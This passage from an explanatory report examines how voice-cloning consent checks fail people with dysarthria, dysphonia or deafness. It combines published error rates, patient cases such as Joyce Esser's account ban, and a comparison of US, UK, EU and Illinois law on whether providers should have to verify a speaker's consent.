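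The checks also exclude people who don't speak a supported language, however clear their speech. Descript accepts its consent statement only in English, while OpenAI has scripts in 16 languages and Google in 25. Speech recognisers may also be less accurate on dysarthric speech in languages other than English, because most collections of dysarthric speech are in English (Shah, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025).

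*Latent Phrase Matching for Dysarthric Speech* (2023) tested Apple's speech recogniser on phrases from EasyCall, a collection of Italian speech from 31 people with dysarthria and 25 without. The recogniser got 53.4% of words wrong for speakers with dysarthria and 8.7% for those without. The software is now several years old, so the gap may have narrowed.

### Matching a voice that has changed

Studies of speaker matching appear to conflict. *The effect of speech pathology on automatic speaker verification* (Tayebi Arasteh, Weise and colleagues, 2022) found no disadvantage for people with dysarthria. In groups of 85 adults, the equal error rate, the rate at which wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are equally frequent, was 2.91% for those with dysarthria and 3.12% for healthy adults, a difference well within chance. Across the whole collection of more than 3,800 speakers, how easily a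 speech recogniser could understand someone was almost unrelated to how well the software identified them.

Halpern and colleagues did find a disadvantage when they compared recordings made before and after surgery by six patients with mostly advanced tongue tumours. The equal error rate was 1.00% when both recordings came from before the operation, 6.35% when the pool included recordings made within a month after surgery, and 3.50% when it included those made about six months after. In a second group of six patients with early-stage tumours, it rose only from zero to 0.13%.

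The two studies are consistent if the difficulty comes from a change in the voice rather than the impairment itself. Slurred speech can be as distinctive as clear speech, so the software can match two slurred recordings of the same person. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues compared only recordings of people who already had the condition. They also trained their model on patients' speech, while most speaker-matching models are trained mainly on healthy voices. The software has trouble when it must match a patient's reading today to a recording made before her speech changed, such as a wedding video from ten years ago. A consent check makes that comparison when she tries to clone the voice she used to have.

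A third result fits neither study well. *InterBias-SV* (Kamel, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on TORGO and found equal error rates of 30% to 33% for healthy and dysarthric speakers alike, with no trend by severity. Five of the models weren't trained to tell speakers apart, and these did much worse across the whole benchmark. The paper presents the TORGO numbers as descriptive, partly because the team couldn't confirm which recordings each model had compared. These results are a reason not to put much weight on any single test.

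The most relevant measurement would compare the speech of people with ALS before and after the disease affected it, but nobody appears to have published one. Halpern and colleagues studied people with mild to moderate speech impairment from surgery and found that the software did worse for patients whose speech was more impaired, so the result for advanced ALS could be considerably worse than 6.35%.

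### Of 1,000 genuine applicants

If 1,000 people asked to clone their own voices, and the software only had to match each person's reading with their recordings, it would reject 10 of them at the rate Halpern and colleagues found before surgery. It would reject about 64 at the rate for the month after surgery and 35 at the six-month rate.

The figure of 64 is probably too low. First, the 6.35% is an equal error rate, so to reject only 64 impaired speakers, the provider would have to lower its threshold until it also accepted 6.35% of impostors. If it kept the threshold that worked for healthy voices, which accepted only 1% of impostors, it would reject more than 64. Second, the 6.35% appears to come from a pool that included pairs recorded at the same stage, which are easier to match. Someone who has only old recordings would face only the harder pairs.

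The recogniser also has to transcribe the speaker's words accurately enough. The next table combines the two steps for a 15-word phrase with three mistakes allowed. It uses the best service's error rates on dysarthric speech and the 6.35% rejection rate for a changed voice. For healthy speakers, it uses an error rate of at most 5%.

| 1,000 genuine applicants | Rejected over the words | Rejected in all |
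|---|---|---|
| Healthy speech | 0–5 | 10–15 |
| Mild dysarthria, changed voice | Almost none | About 64 |
| Moderate dysarthria, changed voice | About 268 | About 314 |
| Severe dysarthria, changed voice | About 988 | About 988 |

These estimates are illustrations, because they combine data from English speakers with cerebral palsy or ALS and Dutch cancer patients, and because a provider's software may be better or worse than the models tested. They still indicate that the voice comparison causes most rejections of people with mild dysarthria, while the check of the spoken words causes most rejections of people with moderate or severe dysarthria. Lowering the voice threshold, the obvious accommodation, would therefore do little for people with moderate or severe dysarthria, and it would let more impostors pass.

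No provider seems to publish how many speakers with impaired speech it turns away. PatientDesk AI doesn't break down its 0.5% figure to show them separately. ElevenLabs knows which applicants to its free programme failed the reading and later passed manual verification, so it could calculate a rate without running new tests.

### When somebody else gives permission

People who can't speak can't pass a live reading. A spouse or a lawyer with power of attorney might be able to sign most other documents for them, but Speechify doesn't accept another person's permission. After a failed reading, the company advises only recording it again or having the right person speak. It describes no alternative for people who can't, although its support staff may make private exceptions.

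Requiring a fresh reading can also shut out people who banked their voice before losing their speech. One woman told the MND Association's podcast that she had banked her voice with SpeakUnique in 2023 and wanted to know whether newer technology could improve it. Benson replied that the recordings belong to her, and that she could ask for the files and try them with an AI voice service. If she has since lost her speech, she couldn't clone her voice with any company that requires a fresh reading, however good the recordings are.

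Fixed consent statements work better for people who expect to lose their speech. Because OpenAI and Microsoft accept older consent recordings, someone with a new diagnosis could record the statement while their speech is clear and use it years later. Voice banks could add a consent sentence to their scripts that names the speaker and the purpose, which would take perhaps 20 seconds to record. The speaker would need to keep the file secure, since someone else could misuse it. A provider would also have to agree to accept it, perhaps after confirming by video that the speaker still wants the clone.

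### Joyce Esser's ban

Someone who has passed every check can still lose the voice afterwards. Joyce Esser, a British woman with motor neurone disease, made a clone with ElevenLabs from old recordings. She lost the voice after typing a message that told someone she called "Hunnie" to "get your arse in gear" and mentioned needing to put her knickers on.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Woman Made Her AI Voice Clone Say 'Arse.'* (2025), which reproduces part of an *MIT Technology Review* report, includes the woman's description of what followed. ElevenLabs warned her the next day about inappropriate language, and a human then banned her. After she contacted the company, it apologised and restored her account. The headline attributes the ban to the word "arse", but according to the report the reason was still unclear, and may have been her mention of knickers or something else.

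This was a failure of moderation, not of the consent check, since nobody disputed that the voice was hers. It also did more harm than an ordinary false alarm. A podcaster with a suspended account can record the episode himself, but Esser's clone was stored online, so the suspension took away the voice she talked with. By her account a person made the decision, which suggests that human review doesn't help much if the reviewer doesn't know, or doesn't consider, that the customer is a patient.

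ElevenLabs could prevent most such mistakes by marking the accounts of people in its voice-loss programme and requiring a phone call or an email exchange before suspending one. It could stop filtering ordinary swearing on those accounts while still scanning them for scams. If users had a copy of their banked voice on their own device, they could keep speaking with it during an appeal.

Jennifer Wexton's seems to be the only publicly documented case of software failing to make a voice from impaired speech, though there may well be others. She mentioned that Apple's software had failed only because a reporter was already interviewing her, and most people whom the software rejects probably give up or try something else. People who fail a consent check are even less likely to make news.

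### Waiting

ElevenLabs doesn't appear to publish how long manual verification usually takes. The three days that Bridging Voice promises cover only the application for a free licence, which comes before the voice is made. Users and clinicians have also said little publicly about delays in manual verification.

People who bank their voices do complain about an earlier delay. When the MND Association asked its members about voice banking, several stressed the importance of finishing quickly. One of them, Anna, said that waiting for an NHS appointment had slowed her down and made her voice bank worse. Benson advises asking the care team for an urgent referral, or starting to record without a therapist, since the banks' own instructions are easy to follow. She also suggests seeing a private therapist, though not everyone can afford one.

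Waiting a month to record can make the cloned voice permanently worse, because the patient's speech keeps changing. Manual verification that takes a month does not affect existing recordings, but the patient must use a standard voice during that time. For someone with two years to live, a month is about 4% of the time left.

### How clones treat a disordered voice

Some people with impaired speech want a cloned voice that sounds the way they do now. They may prefer their current voice, or may never have had another. Research suggests that cloning models will not always reproduce it.

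In *Can Artificial Intelligence Accurately Clone Dysphonic Voices?*, Bottalico, Nudelman and colleagues used a commercial system to clone the voices of 12 people from about a minute of speech each. Six had healthy voices, and six had dysphonia, which makes a voice rough, strained or breathy. More than 60 listeners took part in three online experiments. They found it hard to pick out the clones of healthy voices but did better with the clones of dysphonic ones, probably because the system had smoothed out the roughness. In background noise, the clones of dysphonic voices were significantly easier to understand than the people's own speech.

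Many patients would welcome a voice that is recognisably theirs but easier to follow in a café. The smoothing is a drawback, though, for researchers who want synthetic examples of voice disorders and for anyone who considers the roughness part of who they are. It may also make people with dysphonia slightly harder to impersonate, though a worried relative on a bad phone line might not notice the change. The study covered only six disordered voices. Clones of slurred speech may also behave differently, because dysphonia affects the sound of the voice, while dysarthria affects the movements that shape words.

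### What deaf and hard-of-hearing people ask for

Deaf speakers run into several of these problems at once. Many have an accent that speech recognisers often misunderstand. *Seeing the Voice, Preserving the Self* (Atemnkeng, Boudreault and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which commercial recognisers got more than 70% of words wrong, even for deaf speakers whom people understood very well. At that rate a live reading would fail almost every time, even though the speaker is healthy and her voice hasn't changed.

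Atemnkeng and colleagues discussed text-to-speech, including voice cloning, with 27 deaf and hard-of-hearing people in the United States through focus groups, design workshops and tests of early designs. Participants wanted explicit consent before anyone clones a voice, disclosure when a voice is synthetic, and a way to hold people responsible for misuse. They also worried about where a company would keep their voice and who could use it. When asked whether they would want to use their own voice, several said no because of privacy, and one doubted that even built-in protection would be enough to earn their trust.

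Consent means less if the speaker can't judge what she has agreed to. Many deaf people can't tell by listening whether a clone sounds like them, or whether it sounds angry. One participant happily showed the researchers a text-to-speech voice, then learned that it was robotic and might have put off hearing people. The researchers therefore tried showing the sound on screen as emojis, a moving waveform, and karaoke-style captions. The four people who tested the designs found none of them sufficient alone. For example, the waveform showed pitch and volume well, but not whether a voice was excited or shouting.

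The same difficulty applies when a clone is misused. A deaf person may depend on somebody else to notice a fake clip of her voice, which a hearing person might recognise herself. She would therefore benefit more than most from a provider that notifies speakers whenever someone uploads a voice matching theirs.

Participants also disagreed with the assumption that a clone should make a deaf person sound hearing. People in the second workshop considered the option to keep a deaf accent essential, while others may want to remove it so that strangers understand them. The team thinks removing the accent is probably feasible with adapted versions of current methods, but keeping it is a major challenge because models learn mostly from typical speech. A consent statement worded only as "a synthetic version of my voice" doesn't specify whether the clone will keep the accent.

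Reading an English sentence aloud is an awkward way to give consent for someone whose first language is American Sign Language. One participant pointed out that people forget a deaf person may not understand written text. A provider could show the statement in sign language and accept a signed answer on video, with a reviewer who signs. This would cost more than software, but it would be better evidence that the person knew what they were agreeing to.

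### Who the special routes miss

Providers can reply that people who fail the reading can use manual verification or voice banks. These options do work for many people with ALS, who have a diagnosis that nobody disputes, a charity that knows the process, and a decent chance of finding a voicemail or a wedding video. Even a very poor recording can be enough, as Sarah Ezekiel's eight-second clip was.

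The checks also shut out fewer people than the error rates suggest, because many clones don't require one. Someone with dysarthria can make an instant clone at ElevenLabs for $6 by stating that the voice is hers. She would face a check if she wanted a professional clone or used a stricter company, and the checks would shut out more people if companies started requiring a reading for every clone.

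But the special routes reach few people. About 7,000 have used ElevenLabs' programme, while hundreds of thousands of people in the United States alone have dysarthria. Most of them may never want a clone, so the gap doesn't measure unmet need. But it suggests that the companies designed their exceptions for people who are losing their speech entirely, not for the larger group who will continue to speak with an impairment.

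People still waiting for a diagnosis can't yet apply for the free licence, and their speech may be getting worse. They can bank their voice in the meantime, but those recordings won't help with a company that later requires a live reading.

ElevenLabs could include people whose country or condition no partner charity covers by accepting their applications directly and doing the checking itself.

Even a generous consent rule cannot restore the voice of someone who has no early recordings. If Ezekiel's eight seconds had been lost, she could have used a donor's voice, and the donor could have read any phrase the provider required.

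The current system may work worst for someone with cerebral palsy who wants to narrate her own book. Her speech has always been slurred, so she has no healthier recordings to match and no voice loss to document. The evidence from Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues suggests that software would easily match her sample to her reading, but it would reject her because it couldn't make out the words. A member of staff who knew the phrase could listen to her read it and would probably be able to tell within a minute that she had, so she wouldn't need to send a passport and a letter from a neurologist.

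## Whether law should require providers to verify consent

No law clearly requires a provider to have an employee listen to that woman, and very little law requires it to check anyone's consent. In the United States and the European Union, a company can still sell voice clones with only a ticked box as evidence of consent, without clearly breaking any rule written for cloning.

### Two positions

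One view is that providers should choose their own safeguards. *Is This Real?*, a September 2026 overview by the law firm Wiley Rein, advises companies to adopt measures that fit their risks, such as testing before release, filters on inputs and outputs, and a complaints procedure. This is advice to clients and not an argument against regulation, but a law that prescribes specific safeguards could become outdated or exclude workable alternatives. A law written in 2023 might have required a recorded consent statement, which anyone with a second cloning tool can now fake. A law that required speaker matching would have ruled out Hugging Face's consent gate, which works without it.

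The opposite view is that whoever makes the clone should have to prove that the speaker agreed. In August 2026 more than 80 performers, including Hugh Bonneville and Nicola Coughlan, backed an open letter to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, according to The News International's *Hollywood stars back UK campaign against AI voice cloning* (2026). The campaign, Save Our Voices Now, demands that every person own their voice as intellectual property, that the legal burden of proving consent fall "on the AI developer, not the individual", and that people be able to enforce the right in UK courts against any platform with UK users, wherever the company is based.

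Consumer Reports wants something less radical. It argues that American law may already require reasonable safeguards, and that regulators should enforce it.

### The consumer protection argument

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Brookman (2025), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, his Senate testimony for Consumer Reports, applied this test to AI tools that fraudsters misuse. The requirement that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury fits voice cloning well, because a woman whose voice a stranger takes from a public video was never the provider's customer and could not have chosen a more careful company.

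Brookman's best precedent is Qchex, a service that let customers create cheques drawn on any bank account number. Qchex had no reasonable way to check that the account belonged to the customer, and the FTC successfully sued it. A cloning service that accepts any recording looks much the same, with a voice in place of the account number. The FTC has also brought nearly a hundred cases since 2005 against companies that failed to protect personal data from attackers.

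None of this would make a provider liable for every scam because, as Brookman explains, the FTC steps in only when a company skipped a cost-effective measure that would have prevented a greater harm. Suppose 10,000 people ask for clones, 100 of them are impostors, and each reading takes a minute. The readings take about 167 hours, which costs roughly $3,300 at $20 an hour. If a scam takes $5,000 from a family, the check saves more than it costs as soon as one impostor gives up, but it prevents nothing if all 100 switch to an open-weight model. Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports assessment, told Claburn that open-source software complicates matters, but she still thinks it is worth pushing American companies to do better.

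The comparison with Qchex is also imperfect because hardly anyone has an honest reason to write cheques on a stranger's account, whereas most people who clone a voice probably do have an honest reason. Brookman allows for this difference by arguing that a company's duty should grow with the likelihood and severity of misuse.

No court or regulator appears to have decided whether a cloning company broke section 5 by failing to check consent. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) raised the question in its complaint about Speechify and also cited state consumer laws and digital forgery statutes. No outcome is public.

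The FTC may be reluctant to act. In 2024 it acted against Rytr, a service that could write unlimited fake reviews, and Brookman cited the case as a model. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order, saying the complaint had not met the legal standard and the order burdened AI innovation. The agency is also short of staff, with 1,221 in May 2025, down from 1,746 in 1979. It cannot fine most first offenders under section 5, and a 2021 Supreme Court ruling took away its main way of recovering victims' money.

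### What the other federal rules cover

The FTC has a separate rule against impersonation, but it covers only people who pose as a government body or a business, so someone who pretends to be a victim's grandson has to be prosecuted for ordinary fraud. Consumer Reports (2025) pointed out this gap, and also that no federal law specifically bans making an AI copy of someone's voice without consent.

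In February 2024 the FTC proposed to extend the rule to impersonation of individuals. The proposal would also have covered companies that supply a tool when they know, or have reason to know, that customers use it for impersonation. This is probably the closest any federal proposal has come to imposing a duty on cloning providers. Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down on AI voice* asks the agency to resume the work.

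The Federal Communications Commission ruled in the same month that an AI voice counts as an artificial voice under the law on automated calls, so a caller generally needs the recipient's consent. The ruling binds the caller but not the company whose software made the voice.

### The NO FAKES Act

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would give every person a property right in realistic digital copies of their voice and face, and let them sue anyone who knowingly made an unauthorised copy available to the public. The bill would not require anyone to verify consent.

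The bill is much more lenient with the makers of tools. A maker is liable only if the product is primarily designed to copy specifically identified people without permission, has little other commercial purpose, or is marketed for that purpose. A website that advertises unauthorised clones of one named singer would be liable, but a general service that will clone anybody for $6 would not, because the bill expressly protects products that are merely capable of making such copies. ElevenLabs could drop its consent checks without becoming more liable under this bill.

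The bill also does little for fraud victims. It covers copies made available to the public, so a clone played to one victim over the phone probably doesn't count. Performers would gain the most. The backers listed by Senator Marsha Blackburn's office include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the recording industry's trade association and YouTube.

It would, however, set a higher standard of consent than most providers do. A licence to use a living person's voice would have to be written and signed, last no more than ten years and include a "reasonably specific description of the intended uses". The sentence that OpenAI has speakers read doesn't mention any use, so an advertising agency could not rely on it alone. Telling listeners that the voice is synthetic would not be a defence.

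The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the NO FAKES Act in June 2026. On 30 September, Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). It does not appear to have moved since. Until it passes, people have to rely on a patchwork of state laws, according to the law firm Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*.

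### Tennessee, California and the European Union

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, was an early law to explicitly protect voices from AI copying. Like the proposed federal NO FAKES Act, it covers anyone who supplies a tool, as well as the user, but only if the tool's primary purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without authorisation. A general cloning service can reasonably argue that its primary purpose is narration. Tennessee's law would survive the NO FAKES Act, which preserves claims over such tools under state laws that existed on 2 January 2025. A state that passed a tougher law now might lose part of it, because the bill would override newer state voice rights in films, songs and other expressive works.

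The duties that California and the EU place on providers concern labelling. California's AI Transparency Act requires large generative AI services to embed a hidden marker in what they produce and to offer a detection tool. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio in a form that machines can detect, and professional users who publish a deepfake to disclose that it is one. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, though the European Commission had proposed extra time for systems already on sale, so some older services may have started later.

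These duties require honesty toward listeners, but not consent from the people whose voices are cloned. A provider could clone voices without permission and still comply fully with Article 50 if it marked the audio.

| Law | Status in late 2026 | Does it reach the provider? | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, section 5 | In force | Perhaps, if its safeguards are unreasonably weak | No list, but benefits count against harm |
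| FTC impersonation rule | In force | No, only the impersonator | Does not cover posing as a private person |
| NO FAKES Act | Bill, blocked in the Senate | Only if the tool is mainly for unauthorised copies of identified people | News, documentary, commentary, satire, parody |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | In force | Only if that is the tool's primary purpose | News, commentary, satire, parody |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Start date August 2026 | Yes, it must mark the audio | Lighter disclosure for art and satire |
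| Illinois biometric privacy law | In force | Yes, if it makes a voiceprint without written consent | Patients in a health care setting |

### When the safeguard breaks privacy law

Checking consent can expose a provider to lawsuits under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which covers voiceprints. Before a company collects a voiceprint, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long, and get a signed release, which can be electronic. People can sue without showing harm and claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or deliberate one. For 10,000 people, that comes to between $10 million and $50 million.

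A customer who clones her own voice can sign the release beforehand. But an impostor might upload a stranger's wedding speech and then read the challenge phrase himself. To detect that the voices differ, the software has to turn the stranger's speech into an embedding, which is very likely a voiceprint. The stranger has not signed a release, so the provider may have broken the law by trying to protect her. A blocklist has the same problem, because it stores the voiceprints of hundreds of public figures who may never have agreed to it.

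A company that accepted a ticked box as proof of consent, without comparing voices, would avoid this risk. It might still face some legal risk, because a cloning model also turns the reference recording into numbers that describe the voice, and it isn't settled whether those numbers count as a voiceprint. Still, the law gives a cautious company a reason to check less.

Providers can reduce the danger but not remove it. PatientDesk AI gets separate consent to the voice matching, but from the person at the microphone, who may not be the person in the sample. Software could check the spoken words first and compare voices only if the words are correct, which would spare some victims the comparison. A narrow exemption for voiceprints that a company uses only to verify consent and then immediately deletes would be a better remedy. European data protection law poses a similar difficulty because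 it generally bars companies from using biometric data to identify someone without her explicit consent or another specific justification.

xAI does not say why it excludes Illinois, but the most likely reason is that individuals can sue under the state's biometric law. Texas has a biometric law that covers voiceprints too, but only the attorney general can sue under it, and xAI sells there. xAI also sells in Tennessee, so laws on likeness are probably not its concern. The Illinois exclusion extends to xAI's enterprise route, for which it documents no speaker matching, so the company may be wary of holding any voice data in the state.

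### What moving the burden of proof would change

Under present rules, a narrator who finds her voice in an app generally has to prove that the voice is a copy of hers and that she never agreed to it. Proving that she never agreed is difficult, but the developer could settle the matter by producing a contract or a consent recording, if it has one. Putting the burden of proof on the developer makes sense because it would hold any evidence of consent, and doing so would give every developer a reason to collect that evidence.

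The British proposal does not define what would count as proof of consent. A ticked box would prove almost nothing. If courts accepted consent recordings at face value, an impostor could submit a synthetic one, and the developer could use it to defeat a claim by the person whose voice it had copied. Parliament would have to set a standard, such as a recording of a fresh phrase, speaker matching and a test for synthetic speech, and keep updating it. Developers would also have to keep the evidence for as long as anyone could sue, which is in tension with the duty to delete biometric data quickly.

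The change would help narrators much more than the families that scammers phone. A narrator can hear the app and sue the company behind it. A scam victim who can't name the software has nobody to sue, so who bears the burden makes no difference to her. A regulator that can inspect providers before anyone complains would help her more than a right to sue.

### A small provider abroad

Under the campaign's proposal, an honest five-person company abroad that sells voice clones online and has a few thousand British customers would have three choices. It could build a consent check, which is feasible, since PatientDesk AI built one for its Turkish model. It could rent a check from a larger company, or it could refuse British customers, as xAI refuses those in Illinois. Some firms would choose to refuse, leaving British users with fewer services.

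A dishonest provider will ignore the law. A UK court could award damages against it, but collecting them would require assets in Britain or the help of a foreign court. Pressure on app stores and payment companies would probably work better. The NO FAKES Act includes a version of this, letting a person notify an app store that has registered under the law. But it applies only to tools made mainly for unauthorised copies, so a general cloning app would stay up.

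Some laws exempt small companies. California's watermarking law, for example, applies only to services with more than a million monthly users. That exemption is reasonable for watermarks, but in a consent rule it would send impostors to small firms, because a scammer needs only one lax provider.

A legal requirement to verify consent suits open-weight models least. The team behind BanglaBox cannot know who uses the downloaded model to clone a voice, let alone prove that the speaker agreed. A court would have to either excuse the developer, which would leave a large gap in the law, or hold it liable for clones made by strangers, which would amount to a ban on releasing such models.

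### A patient who cannot speak

If a law accepted only a live reading as proof of consent, a woman with advanced ALS could not clone her voice from old videos. A law that accepted any reasonable evidence would let providers verify her consent manually.

The burden of proof could hurt her even under the more flexible rule. A provider would face a lawsuit for wrongly accepting a request but at most a complaint for wrongly refusing one, so staff would learn to refuse unusual applications like hers. Lawmakers could balance this by protecting providers that carry out a documented manual review in good faith, and by requiring every provider to offer one. In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 already requires service providers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled customers, and a verification law could build on that duty.

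Existing laws mostly don't restrict a disabled person who clones her own voice, because she needs nobody else's permission. Illinois exempts information captured from a patient in a health care setting, which might cover a clone made by a hospital but probably not one she made at home on a website. The EU's disclosure duty does not apply to personal use, though she might have to disclose the clone if she used it at work. The NO FAKES Act has no exception for disability.

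She could have trouble licensing her voice under that bill, say to the publisher of her memoir. The version introduced in May let an "authorized representative" sign for a living adult. The committee's version dropped those words, so she would have to sign herself. Many people with ALS could do that electronically with an eye tracker. Someone who had lost the capacity to agree could not, and it is unclear whether a court would accept a signature from her husband under a power of attorney. The stricter wording makes sense as protection against managers, relatives and carers who would sell a person's voice without asking. Allowing a court-approved representative, as the bill already does for children, would keep most of that protection.
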